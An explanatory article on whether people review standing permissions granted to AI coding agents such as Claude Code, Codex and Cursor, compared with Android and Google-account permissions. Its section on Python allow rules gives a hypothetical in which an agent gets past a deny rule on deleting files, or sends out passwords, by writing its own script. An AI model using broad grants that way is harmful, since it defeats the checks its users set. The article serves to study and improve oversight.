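# Do people review the standing permissions they give to AI agents and other automated systems?

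## What is a standing permission, and what counts as reviewing it?

A standing permission, or standing grant, lets a system act without asking again until someone changes the grant or it expires. People have long given such permissions to phone apps that read their location and to services that connect to their email accounts. They now also give them to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as running commands, editing files or sending messages. The user decides ahead of time which kinds of action the agent may take alone. Reviewing those decisions later is a separate habit from making them carefully, and most of the research on agents so far is about how users make them.

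Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, might ask a developer for permission to run `npm test`, the command that runs a JavaScript project's tests. She can say no, say yes once, or say yes and tell it not to ask again for `npm test *`. She picks the last option because she expects to run the tests forty times this week. According to Anthropic's permissions documentation, Claude Code then saves an allow rule (a setting that lets matching actions run without a prompt) in a file at the root of the project's repository. The rule is permanent and applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository. The asterisk stands for any text, so the rule covers the command with any options that follow it. A month later, she no longer gets the prompts and has forgotten that the rule exists.

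The rule may well be harmless. It is in force all the same, and nobody is looking at it.

### Tiers, durations and modes

A permission tier is the level of authority a user assigns to a kind of action. Most products have versions of allow, ask and never, under different names. The labels below for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, come from OpenAI's *Rules*, and those for the code editor VS Code come from Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*. The labels for the Claude chatbot come from *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), which recorded them during a walkthrough of five commercial agents.

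| Product | Runs without asking | Asks each time | Never runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | allow | ask | deny |
| Codex (commands outside its sandbox) | allow | prompt | forbidden |
| Claude chatbot | Always allow | Needs approval | Blocked |
| VS Code terminal rules | true | false | no such value |

In the VS Code row, a rule set to "false" makes the editor ask the user rather than banning the action. When rules conflict, Claude Code and Codex both apply the strictest one. For example, a Claude Code rule that denies every `aws` command overrides a narrower rule that allows one harmless `aws` command.

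Yan (2026) points out in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that only "allow" and "never" rules settle anything in advance. Under an "ask" rule, the user decides on each action through a runtime prompt, a request for approval when the system is about to act. The label also doesn't always match what the system can do without approval. Michael and Roesner saw the Claude chatbot create an email draft without asking them, even though they had selected "Needs approval". The only way they found to stop this kind of automatic approval was to block the tool entirely.

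A grant has a scope, which is the set of actions, data or places it covers, and a duration, which is how long it lasts. Microsoft's *Your first agent session* separates the two. An approval can cover one exact command, every command with the same beginning, or all terminal commands, and it can last for a session, for a project or for good. It makes little sense to count an approval of any command for one afternoon as the same thing as a permanent approval of one command.

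Approvals that look similar can also last for different lengths of time. In Claude Code, telling the agent not to ask again about a shell command saves a permanent rule, while a comparable approval for file edits ends with the session. Codex saves an approved command to a file in the user's home directory and reads that file every time it starts, so the approval can carry over to other projects.

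Besides individual rules, these tools have modes, which set the approval policy for a whole session. VS Code has Manual, Assisted (a language model checks each action and passes doubtful ones to the user) and Allow all. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate controls in Codex. A sandbox limits which files and networks a command can technically reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must stop and ask. Claude Code has more modes than either. Manual asks before most actions, `acceptEdits` lets file edits through, `plan` has the agent research and propose without editing, `dontAsk` runs only what the user has approved beforehand, and `bypassPermissions` runs nearly everything. In auto mode, a second model checks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, auto is now the built-in starting mode for interactive terminal and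 VS Code sessions, so a user who has never changed the setting is working under a policy Anthropic chose.

The effect of a saved rule depends on the Claude Code mode. Deny rules apply in every mode, but allow rules have no effect in `bypassPermissions` because that mode already permits almost everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one covering every Python command, but leaves it in the settings file. The rule applies again as soon as the user changes mode, which can take a single press of Shift+Tab, even if the rule has been inactive for months.

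### What reviewing a grant involves

Product documentation mostly uses "review" for things other than checking a standing permission. A user who answers a runtime prompt is approving only that action, unless she picks an option that saves a rule. A user who follows the agent's output is monitoring its work and might catch overreach, meaning an action beyond the task she assigned. In Codex's "auto-review", a second agent judges a single request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, treats permission and monitoring as separate decisions. Participants' permission choices depended on scope, risk, task and environment. How closely they monitored the agent varied with how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, and how much time and energy they had.

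Reviewing a standing grant means looking at an existing rule and judging whether it should continue. Revising it means narrowing it, widening it or revoking it, which withdraws it completely. Review and revision can each happen without the other. If the developer looks at her `npm test` rule, decides it is fine and closes the window, she has reviewed the rule without revising it. In VS Code, a user can revoke all saved approvals at once with the Reset Tool Confirmations command, without having examined any of them.

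For the developer, a review would go roughly like this:

- **Remember that the rule exists.** This is harder than it sounds, because the rule's whole effect is to remove the prompt that would have reminded her.
- **Find it.** In Claude Code the `/permissions` command lists every rule with the file it comes from. VS Code has a Manage Tool Approval command, and a Codex user can open the rules file itself. There may be more than one place to look, since VS Code's remote agent sessions keep their own approvals.
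- **Understand its scope.** In Claude Code a rule for `ls *` covers the command `ls`, and the same rule without the space also covers a different program, `lsof`. A rule for `devbox run *`, which runs commands inside a development environment, covers anything that follows, including a command to delete files.
- **Judge it.** Does she still need it, and would she accept what the command does today? A list of rules and file names doesn't answer either question by itself.
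- **Change it, or decide to leave it.** Claude Code applies a removal from the agent's next action, though in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, Michael and Roesner found no way inside the app to take back access to a folder.

If she gives up at any step, the settings file looks the same as if she had completed every step and decided to keep the rule.

Researchers have named some of the obstacles to reviewing permissions. Consent fatigue is when people take less care over permission requests as the requests become more numerous or burdensome. A tired user has a reason to grant a broad permission, since it ends the requests. Habituation is a weakening response to a stimulus because it has been repeated. It depends more on the requests being alike than on the workload, so people can pay less attention to a familiar dialog even when they aren't tired. The default effect is people's tendency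 to keep a preset option because it is preset. A saved allow rule works as a preset that the user created herself, since it stays in place until she changes it.

### Measures

| Measure | What it counts over a stated period | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | Grants the user examined | Grants in force |
| Revision rate | Grants the user narrowed, widened or revoked | Grants in force at the start |
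| Revocation rate | Grants the user withdrew completely | Grants in force at the start |
| Dormant share | Grants that the user no longer needs or the system no longer uses | Grants in force |
| Granted-reviewed gap | Grants in force that the user did not examine | A plain number, or a share of grants in force |

Each of these can also count people instead of grants, for example the share of users who opened the list at least once. The two versions can differ greatly when a few users hold most of the rules. Opening a list of eighty rules is weak evidence that anyone read them all.

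A bigger problem is that a simple count treats all grants as equal. If someone has examined ten narrow rules but overlooked one that lets the agent run any shell command, the gap is only one grant in eleven, even though the overlooked rule is much broader than the others. The count is also a poor guide to how many decisions the user made. When a Claude Code user approves several commands joined together and asks not to see the prompt again, the program saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five from one click.

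Codex can log whether each approval or denial came from the user or from the configuration, though this logging is off by default. An organisation could use these logs to see how much of the agent's work relies on decisions people made earlier. But the representative events that OpenAI lists don't include a user opening the rules file, so the logs wouldn't show how often users inspect their rules.

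Revocations are easier to record, which makes it tempting to read a great deal into them. A low revocation rate can't bear the weight. Leaving aside bulk resets, the rate is a product of three quantities:

revocation rate = share of grants inspected × share of those the user wants to end × share of those she succeeds in ending

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three users each revoke 2% of the permissions they have granted. The first inspects all her grants and is satisfied with the other 98%. The second inspects only 4% and revokes the half she no longer wants. If the grants she hasn't seen resemble the ones she has, nearly half of everything she has granted is still in force against her wishes. The third inspects everything and wants to end a fifth of it, but gets through the menus only one time in ten. To tell these users apart, a study has to measure inspection directly or ask users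 whether they still want particular grants.

### A year of grants, in invented numbers

The number of grants in force behaves like the water in a bath:

grants next month = grants now + new grants − revocations − expiries

Expiry is the automatic end of a grant after a fixed time or a period of disuse. Most approvals that last for one session begin and end within the month, so this count includes few of them.

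As an example with invented numbers, suppose the developer starts January with 12 saved rules, none of which she has examined in the past year. Each month she adds 6 rules and revokes 1, usually because it has annoyed her, and no rules expire. At the end of June she reads every rule on the list and keeps them all. After that, she revokes only rules she read in June.

| End of | New in quarter | Revoked | Expired | In force | In force and examined in past 12 months | Granted-reviewed gap |
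|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 18 | 3 | 0 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| June | 18 | 3 | 0 | 42 | 42 | 0 |
| September | 18 | 3 | 0 | 57 | 39 | 18 |
| December | 18 | 3 | 0 | 72 | 36 | 36 |

She ends the year with 12 + 72 − 12 − 0 = 72 grants. She has examined 36 of these within the past twelve months, so the granted-reviewed gap is 72 − 36 = 36, or half of the grants in force. The size of the gap depends heavily on the stated period. If the standard were "examined in the past three months", the December gap would be all 72. June's thorough review closed the gap, but it reopened over six months of ordinary use, with no change in her behaviour.

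Her revocation rate also falls, because she has more permissions in December than in July. One revocation is about 2.4% of 42 permissions in July, but about 1.5% of 67 in December. Her behavior hasn't changed, though an outside observer might conclude from the lower rate that she had grown happier with her settings.

The number of permissions in force stays level only when revocations and expiries together match new grants. Anthropic reported that the share of Claude Code users with a hand-made allow rule for shell commands was rising in mid-2026, which is some evidence that users are adding grants. If a user adds 6 grants a month and revokes 2% of those in force each month, the total climbs towards 6 ÷ 0.02 = 300, where the 2% she revokes equals the 6 she adds. Automatic expiry of another 10% each month would lower that ceiling to 6 ÷ 0.12 = 50, provided she didn't grant the expired permissions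 again.

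## How much standing authority do users of AI agents build up?

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that, as of June, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had manually created a rule giving it standing permission to run at least some shell commands. These commands can start programs, change files and reach the internet. Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

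Many of the rules are very broad. Anthropic found that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% covered an interpreter, such as Python or Node. An interpreter runs whatever code it receives, so Anthropic considers allowing one much the same in practice as allowing any command.

Anthropic published these figures when it announced that auto mode would become the default, partly to argue that users weren't really reviewing what they approved. A high count of near-unlimited rules supports that argument. The counts may well be right, but outsiders can't check them, and Anthropic isn't precise about what some of the percentages are shares of.

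| Figure | Share of what | What Anthropic leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% have made an allow rule for shell commands | Active command-line users, June 2026 | Whether a rule saved by clicking "don't ask again" counts as manually created |
| 5% allow any command, another 43% allow an interpreter | Either all active command-line users or only those with a rule | Which of the two |
| 62% have used bypass mode or "don't ask again" | "Users" | Which users, and over what period |
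| 25% start in bypass mode | Interactive sessions | How many people run those sessions |

The most important ambiguity is whether the 5% and the 43% are shares of all active users or only of the 49.5% who have any rule. If they are shares of all active users, 48% of active users have a rule that permits nearly everything, which is 97% of those with any rule. If they are shares of the users with rules, the total is 48% of that group, or about 24% of active users.

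Anthropic adds that "that share" was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every 5 weeks, but again doesn't make clear which share it means. A rising share of users with a rule doesn't mean that anyone's list is getting longer. The developer with 72 rules counts once, as she did when she had only one rule. The share can also rise because people without rules stop using the product.

Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once may count the same toward the 62% as someone who works in bypass mode every day. Heavy users, by contrast, count many times toward the 25%. As a hypothetical example, if one user in ten always started in bypass mode and ran three times as many sessions as each of the others, that tenth of users would account for 25% of all sessions.

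### Why a rule for Python permits almost anything

The rule `Bash(python:*)` matches any command whose text starts with `python`. It does not restrict which Python program the agent runs, as Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues point out in *Scanning the Harness* (2026), a study of agent configurations in public repositories.

Suppose a developer allows `python` because the agent keeps running a harmless script that reformats dates. She also denies `rm`, the usual command for deleting files. The agent then writes a script called `cleanup.py` that deletes a folder using Python's own functions. Running it needs no approval because the command starts with `python`, and the deny rule doesn't apply because the script doesn't use `rm`. The same script could also send a file of passwords to another computer. Only a control outside these rules, such as a sandbox or the limits on her user account, could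 stop the script.

She may not have deliberately chosen to allow every Python program. UpGuard (2026), a security company that studied Claude Code settings, explains that a saved rule has to be broad enough to cover the next variation of a command, so Claude Code may propose one that allows any arguments. By accepting such a rule to stop questions about one script, she could allow every script the agent might write.

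Dangerous rules are easy to overcount, though. The file-searching command `find` has an option, `-exec`, that runs another program on the files it finds. UpGuard therefore treated `find` rules as a route to running arbitrary commands, and found them in 29.0% of the settings files it examined. Kapner and colleagues did the same at first, but dropped 62 findings after learning from Claude Code's documentation that a wildcard rule for `find` doesn't approve the `-exec` or `-delete` forms. They consulted the documentation in September 2026, eight months after UpGuard published, so the exclusion may not have applied to every file in UpGuard's sample. Even so, the 29.0% is a poor measure of how many files grant unlimited authority.

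### Permission files in public repositories

UpGuard, a company outside Anthropic, collected 18,470 Claude Code settings files from public GitHub repositories. Each file held the permissions a user had granted for one project. UpGuard found rules for Python in 14.5% of the files, for Node in 14.4%, and for `bash`, which can run any shell command, in 2.6%. It also found that 22.2% of the files let the agent delete files with `rm`, and 19.7% let it push changes to a remote repository. Only 1.1% contained any deny rule.

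These are shares of files, and a developer with ten projects can contribute ten files. UpGuard's press release, *1 in 5 Developers Grant AI Vibe Coding Tools Unrestricted Workstation Access* (2026), presented a share of files as a share of developers. The sample is also unusual because developers normally keep this settings file out of shared repositories, and UpGuard could only study those who hadn't.

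UpGuard counted files and Anthropic counted people, which might explain much of the gap between UpGuard's 14.5% and Anthropic's 43%. If each of a developer's projects independently had a 14.5% chance of containing a Python rule, a developer with four projects would have a 47% chance of having at least one. The real figure would be lower because projects aren't independent: someone who grants Python access once will probably do it again. UpGuard also published five months before the date of Anthropic's count, and the share may have risen in that time.

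Kapner and colleagues found far fewer broad rules. Of the 2,660 agent setups they examined in public repositories, 67 (2.5%) allowed unrestricted shell access or broad access to a command that can run code. Most of the 2,660 had no settings file in which such a rule could appear. Among the 533 that had settings or hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in the agent's work), the share was 12.6%. The researchers' search favoured repositories that advertise or distribute agent tools. People may well tidy a configuration before sharing it with strangers, so the low figure is weak evidence of the rules developers keep for themselves.

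They also found 101 setups with skills (reusable instructions for an agent) that approve broad use of tools in advance. Claude Code cancels this approval at the user's next message and applies it again the next time the skill runs. Someone who looked only at how long each approval lasts would class it as temporary, although the line in the skill's file that grants it stays until somebody edits it.

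### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Settings files show what users have permitted, but not how closely they watch the agent afterwards. The largest source on that is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of Claude Code use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approvals (full auto-approval) in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. People with around 10 sessions did so in 5% of turns, the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping, compared with around 9% for more experienced users.

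Anthropic interprets this as users switching, as they gain experience, to a kind of oversight that suits long tasks better. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent midway. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

Another possibility is that oversight weakened. Interruptions nearly doubled, but even experienced users let about 91% of turns run without one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on the study, describes experienced users as granting more freedom without intervening much more often.

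A rate per turn can also mislead when turns get longer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found that a typical prompt set off about 5 actions in sessions where the user seemed to be a novice and about 12 where the user seemed expert. Expertise there meant knowledge of the task, not time spent with Claude Code. But if turns lengthened in the same proportion as users gained experience with Claude Code, interruptions would have fallen from 1 to 0.75 per 100 actions, even as the rate per turn rose.

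Much of the interruption rate reflects users steering the work, which takes real attention but isn't the same as checking whether the agent should have the access it's using. When Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason, the largest group (32%) was users supplying missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found a similar pattern. About 65% said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

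The survey offers some support for each reading. Most developers (57%) said they monitored the agent's output and intervened when needed, but only 20% logged or audited its actions. Developers who gave agents more freedom also didn't compensate by using more safeguards. Wu and colleagues found no significant association across 110 comparisons between autonomy in a kind of work and use of a safeguard, but greater autonomy went with less careful approval in 48 of 77 comparisons. The survey recorded volunteers' recollections at one point in time, so it can't show whether anyone's habits changed.

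Agents also get harder to watch as people run more of them at once. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports that 86.6% of its most engaged users started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those ranked between the middle and the top tenth for engagement. If heavy Claude Code users work similarly, the people who auto-approve the most may also have the least attention to give each agent.

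Monitoring is inherently weaker than approval in one respect, because a person can react only to actions that have already begun. A script can delete a folder before anyone can stop it. How much this matters depends on how many actions can be undone. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of agent actions on its public API, the service through which other companies build on its models, appeared irreversible. Monitoring may therefore be enough for most work, provided that another safeguard covers the few irreversible actions.

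The February study supports a modest version of Anthropic's claim, that experienced users haven't stopped paying attention. It doesn't show that these users catch the problems they would have caught by approving each action. It also doesn't measure whether anyone reviewed a standing permission.

### How the same curves could appear if nobody changed

Anthropic compared users at different levels of experience, so the curve could rise even if no individual changed. The people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

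Average auto-approval and interruption rates can both rise without any user changing their behavior, as an example with invented numbers shows. Of 100 new users, 80 are cautious users who auto-approve 14% of their sessions and interrupt 4% of turns. The other 20 are enthusiasts who auto-approve 44% of sessions and interrupt 9% of turns. The group therefore starts with averages of 20% and 5%. If the cautious users gradually leave and only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the averages rise to 44% and 9%, close to what Anthropic reported.

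This effect, called survivorship, could be strong here. The study's figures on experience covered only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the study on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time had averaged about five a day, including weekends. Wu and colleagues found that differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave agents, compared with 2.1% for differences between kinds of work. If people arrive with settled preferences about autonomy, the figures depend heavily on who stays. Anthropic could test for survivorship by following the same accounts from their first 50 sessions to their 750th.

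Changes in the product could also affect the curves. An account normally needs months of use to reach its 750th session, while accounts at their tenth session come from every week of the study. If a new version makes auto-approval easier or more useful, a larger share of sessions will come from after the change at the experienced end of the curve than at the inexperienced end. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the rise may reflect people adjusting a setting they had never wanted, because Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. It also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

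Changes to a product can shift these numbers quickly. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. In Cursor, the card asking for approval of a command included a box labelled "Enable Auto-review", ticked by default, according to a reply in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on the company's support forum. Clicking Run with the box still ticked switched the user to that mode and kept them there. The person who started the thread thought the program was failing to save their settings. In usage data, they would appear to have chosen to give the agent more autonomy.

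An increase in auto-approval could partly reflect a change in the tasks people gave agents over roughly the same period. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the combined share for writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. Someone might reasonably auto-approve an agent that summarises a spreadsheet but not one that repairs a payment system.

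### Cursor, Codex and Copilot

Cursor has published figures on how often its agents are interrupted. In its Auto-review mode, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into acceptable and doubtful) checks actions that the user's allowlist and the sandbox don't already cover. Cursor reports that the classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it checks, and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Cursor also found that sandboxed agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones.

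These figures don't measure how much standing authority users have granted. A chat might run without interruption because the sandbox contains it, or because the user has a very long allowlist. According to the release notes for Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on the allowlist run immediately, so an old entry can let an action run without the classifier checking it.

The survey by Wu and colleagues covers agents from several vendors. Claude Code was among the most-used agents for 79.2% of respondents, GitHub Copilot's agent mode for 58.9% and Codex for 49.5%. About 53% of all respondents said they restricted what agents could access, and 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions. Unlike Anthropic's settings data, these answers depend on what developers remember doing, and a restriction someone set up a year ago may not match what is in force today.

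All of this evidence comes from software work, and people's habits could be worse elsewhere. Anthropic notes that software work is unusually easy to supervise because people can test the output and compare versions before releasing it. When an agent sends email or makes purchases, people have fewer chances to check the result before it affects someone.

### The missing figures on revocation

These sources give some evidence about grants in force, but none reports how often users open, narrow or delete their rules (the inspection, revision and revocation rates from the first section). Anthropic counted the people who had rules in June 2026. UpGuard and Kapner and colleagues recorded what files contained at a single point, and the developers' survey was about supervising current work. UpGuard claims that once a broad Python rule enters a settings file, "it stays there", but a single collection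 of files can't show how long any rule lasted.

Published software packages offer a little indirect evidence that some people don't review their settings files. *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* describes a scan by the security firm Lakera of roughly 46,500 packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Lakera found 428 packages that included a Claude Code settings file, and 33 of those files, about one in thirteen, contained live credentials. Anyone who read one of these 33 files before publishing would have had a good chance of spotting the credentials, so the files probably went unread. But the publishers may not have known that the packaging tool would include the files. The scan did not measure how often people review their rules in ordinary use.

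Researchers could learn more from material that is already public. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) proposes using configuration files to compare repositories where agents have high autonomy with those where people supervise them closely. If a project shares its settings file, the repository's history also records each change to it, so a researcher could see when each rule was added and whether anyone later narrowed or removed it. The history would not show whether anyone reviewed a rule and decided to keep it.

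*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) cites studies of thousands of repositories which found that developers frequently update the instruction files that tell agents how to behave in a project. The same may not be true of permissions. A wrong instruction makes the agent do something annoying, which gives the developer a reason to fix it, but a permission that is too broad usually causes no trouble and helps the agent work more smoothly.

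## How often do people review permissions on phones and online accounts?

Most people say they rarely review permissions. Balash, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts*, found that about four in five people with connected apps said they rarely or never reviewed them. Logs from Android phones show that people do change permissions from time to time, but the rate differs enormously from one set of logs to another. The logs also recorded only changes, so they don't count the times someone read the settings page and changed nothing.

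### How similar are these permissions to an agent's?

Phone and account permissions work much like an agent's allow rules. Someone taps "Allow" once, the permission stays in force, and a settings page lists it for later review. *Evolution of Android's Permission-based Security Model and Challenges* (Solanki, Laxmi and Gaur, 2026) describes how Android moved from all-or-nothing access to letting people choose which sensitive resources each app could use. Since Android 6, apps have asked for a permission when they first need it, and users have been able to withdraw it later.

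Online accounts work similarly. A Google user can let another company's app read her calendar or send email for her, and the app keeps that access until something ends it. Clicking "Sign in with Google" on another website gives that site more limited access. Google lists both kinds of access on one page of her account settings.

The biggest difference between these permissions and those given to agents is that people can more easily foresee what they are allowing. Most people can imagine what an app might do with access to their camera. Even a broad account permission, such as one to read, send and delete all of someone's email, makes clear which data is at stake. But a standing rule that lets an agent run Python covers any program the agent might write later, including programs for tasks the user hasn't thought of yet.

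Agent rules can also be harder to find. Android and Google each gather permissions in one place, while a developer may have a separate Claude Code settings file for every project. But developers probably understand their tools better than the average phone owner, and they see the agent's work all day. The percentages below could therefore be too high or too low for agents.

### Google users and the apps they had forgotten

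Balash and colleagues first surveyed 432 people, of whom 89% recalled using their Google account to sign in to another service and 52% recalled giving an outside app access to their account.

For a second survey, 214 of the same people came back and installed a browser extension that read the page where Google lists connected apps and sign-in links. The survey questions could therefore be about people's own accounts instead of a hypothetical one. In this group, 143 people (67%) had at least one third-party app with access to their account, and 184 (86%) had at least one sign-in link.

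Many people had forgotten giving apps access. Of the 95 who returned for the second survey after saying in the first that they hadn't given any app access, or weren't sure, 52 had in fact done so. The second survey also showed people up to three of their own apps: the newest, the oldest and one chosen at random. A third of those with apps couldn't recall authorising at least one of those shown, and about half hadn't known that at least one could access data in their Google account.

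The researchers then asked how often people reviewed this access.

| Answer | Third-party apps (143 people) | Sign-in links (184 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 24% | 20% |
| Rarely | 56% | 58% |
| Monthly or yearly | 18% | 16% |
| Weekly or daily | 1% (2 people) | 7% (12 people) |

The last row is the remainder after subtracting the other counts. For apps, Balash and colleagues give the combined share for "rarely" and "never" as 79% in one place and 80% in another, but their counts (115 of 143 people) come to 80%. For sign-in links, the combined share is 78%.

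"Rarely" is a vague answer. Because people could also answer "yearly", it might describe someone who checks every eighteen months or someone who checked once, several years ago. About 20% of people with connected apps said they checked at least once a year. That figure is a rough ceiling on regular review, and the true share is probably lower because people tend to give researchers the answer that makes them look responsible. Balash and colleagues suggest treating answers open to this bias as a possible upper bound.

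At least half of the people with any connected apps had three or fewer, though one person had 49. Reading a list of three takes less than a minute, so the number of permissions can't be the whole reason people don't review them.

The apps had held their access for an average of 285 days, with a median of 142 days and a maximum of almost seven years. These figures cover only grants still in force, so the median isn't evidence that people remove apps after about five months. Someone who frequently connects new apps and never removes any would also have many recent grants.

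### Which apps people wanted to keep

With the list in front of them, people wanted to keep most of what they had. They would have removed a fair amount too.

| App shown | Keep | Remove | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest (117 people) | 56% | 30% | 15% |
| Oldest (143 people) | 76% | 20% | 5% |
| Random (85 people) | 60% | 27% | 13% |

The groups differ in size because people with only one app saw just that app, which the researchers counted as their oldest. Altogether, people wanted to remove 86 of the 345 apps they judged, about a quarter. Of the people with apps, 43% wanted to remove at least one.

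Participants most wanted to keep their oldest apps, perhaps because people keep apps connected for years when they like them. Half had used their oldest app within the past week, compared with about a third for the randomly selected app. But Balash and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the three groups, so the age of a grant seems to be a weak guide to whether anyone still wants it.

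To see which factors did matter, the researchers used logistic regression, a statistical model that estimates how each factor changes the odds of an outcome while holding the others constant. The odds of removal are the chance that someone wants to remove an app divided by the chance that they don't, so a 25% chance means odds of 25 to 75, or one third. The last column below shows what that 25% chance would become under each result.

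| What the person said about the app | Odds of wanting to remove it | A 25% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to change which data it can reach | × 5.76 | 66% |
| Used it within the past month | × 0.17 | 5% |
| Finds its access beneficial | × 0.17 | 5% |
| Is concerned about its access | × 1.53 (not significant) | 34% |

Balash and colleagues describe people who wanted a change as "5.8× more likely" to want the app removed, but 5.8 is the ratio of the odds, not of the probabilities. An increase in probability from 25% to 66% makes removal about 2.6 times as likely.

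The link with wanting a change is also less informative than it looks, because Google's page let people remove an app but not take away just one of its permissions. Someone who wanted a note-taking app to stop reading her contacts could only leave it alone or remove it, so wanting a change and wanting a removal were likely to go together. When asked which settings they would change, 27 people described adjusting particular permissions, which the page didn't allow.

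Participants wanted to remove apps they had stopped using or got little benefit from. Their concern about an app's access made no clear difference, nor did whether the app had more permissions than the median. The study was small enough to have missed a moderate effect of concern. Still, if people judge a grant mostly by whether they use the app, they could easily keep a dangerous permission for an app they use every day.

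### Saying they would change settings

After seeing their lists, 105 of the 214 people (49%) said they would change something, and 152 (71%) said they expected to review their apps in six months. Nearly everyone (95%) wanted an email reminder at least once a year, including 55% who wanted one every month.

By comparison, 20% said they had been reviewing their apps at least yearly. Perhaps many people were willing to review their apps but had never thought of it, or perhaps they said they would because saying so took no effort. Balash and colleagues can't tell which, because they didn't check the accounts again. The extension could have read the same page six months later, but the researchers told participants to uninstall it at the end of the survey. Nobody knows how many of the 43% who said they wanted to remove an app did so.

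The formula from the first section gives a rough estimate of how many unwanted apps could keep their access. Suppose a quarter of connected apps are unwanted, and people inspect 20% of their apps in a year and remove the unwanted ones. They would revoke access for 5% of their apps and leave another 20% that are unwanted but not inspected, or four for each one removed. This assumes that people who review their apps have as many unwanted ones as people who don't, which is doubtful because reviewers have presumably removed some already.

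### What Android users know about their permissions

On phones, researchers can record what people do as well as ask them about it. For *I do (not) need that Feature!* (2024), Prange, Knierim and colleagues built an Android app that checked the permissions on a person's phone every two hours for two weeks. When a permission changed, the app prompted the person for the reason. It also gave them a short quiz, at most once a day, on which permissions some of their apps had. The researchers ran the study in April and May 2022 and analysed data from 132 people, mostly Europeans, with an average age of 26.

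These phones carried a lot of permissions. The average participant had 99 apps installed and about 280 permissions switched on.

In the quizzes, a typical question was whether a particular app could currently use the camera.

| The permission was really | Right answer | Wrong answer | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | 49% | 21% | 30% |
| Off | 34% | 31% | 36% |

Excluding "don't know" answers, people were right 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The 21% of wrong answers about permissions that were on are the most worrying, because people believed an app had no access when it did.

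Of the 132 people, 125 knew they could withdraw a permission after granting it, and 92 said they had done so. Only 24 (18%) looked at Android's Permission Manager, the menu that shows which apps hold which permissions, at least once a month. Another 84 (64%) had looked at it but did so less often, and the remaining 24 had never used it, including 9 who didn't know it existed.

Like "rarely" in the Google survey, "less than once a month" could describe someone who checks every six weeks or someone who has opened the menu only once. Frequent checking was uncommon in both studies, but they can't show whether people review permissions more often on their phones than on their Google accounts.

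People who check Android's Permission Manager can still be wrong about what an app is able to do. *Can Systems Explain Permissions Better?* (2021) combined the actual permission settings of 4,636 Android users with interviews and surveys, and identified several common misunderstandings of how these permissions work.

### Were there really 1,802 revocations?

In the same two weeks, Prange and colleagues logged 2,866 permission changes, of which 1,802 were revocations. That is almost 14 revocations per person, or about 5% of the permissions that were on at the start. At that rate, people who granted nothing new would lose nearly three quarters of their permissions in a year. Most people don't treat their phones this way, and the rate is hard to reconcile with the fact that most of the group opened the Permission Manager less than once a month.

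Part of the explanation is how the log counted revocations. It recorded one whenever a permission was on in one scan and off in the next, whatever the cause. It also counted closely related permissions separately, such as 276 revocations of permission to read stored files and 242 of permission to write them, many of which probably happened together. When an app's permissions changed, about four changed together on average. The number of entries is therefore a poor guide to the number of decisions, as it is in Claude Code, where a single click can save five rules.

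Participants probably didn't make some of the recorded revocations themselves. Mi Video, a video player installed on 51 of the phones, had the most revocations. All 31 were for permission to scan for Bluetooth devices, and participants had hardly used the app. It seems unlikely that so many people would independently change that one setting in the same fortnight. A software update seems a more likely explanation, although the study can't confirm it.

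People's own answers raise the same doubt. The log recorded at least one revocation for 125 participants, but when asked halfway through the study, only 92 said they had ever revoked a permission. At least 33 people therefore had a revocation in the log but hadn't reported one. Some may have forgotten, and some may have made their first in the second week, after the researchers pointed them to the Permission Manager. But the number of changes didn't differ significantly between the two weeks, so pointing people there probably doesn't explain much of the gap. When questioned in the study app about 682 of the revocations, participants answered "I didn't think about it" for a fifth of them.

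Android's automatic removal of permissions from unused apps seems to explain few of the revocations. Of the 808 revocations on phones with Android 11 or 12, 32 affected apps that the person hadn't used during the study. One-time permissions could also have looked like revocations, but the researchers searched for apps that repeatedly gained and lost the same permission and found none.

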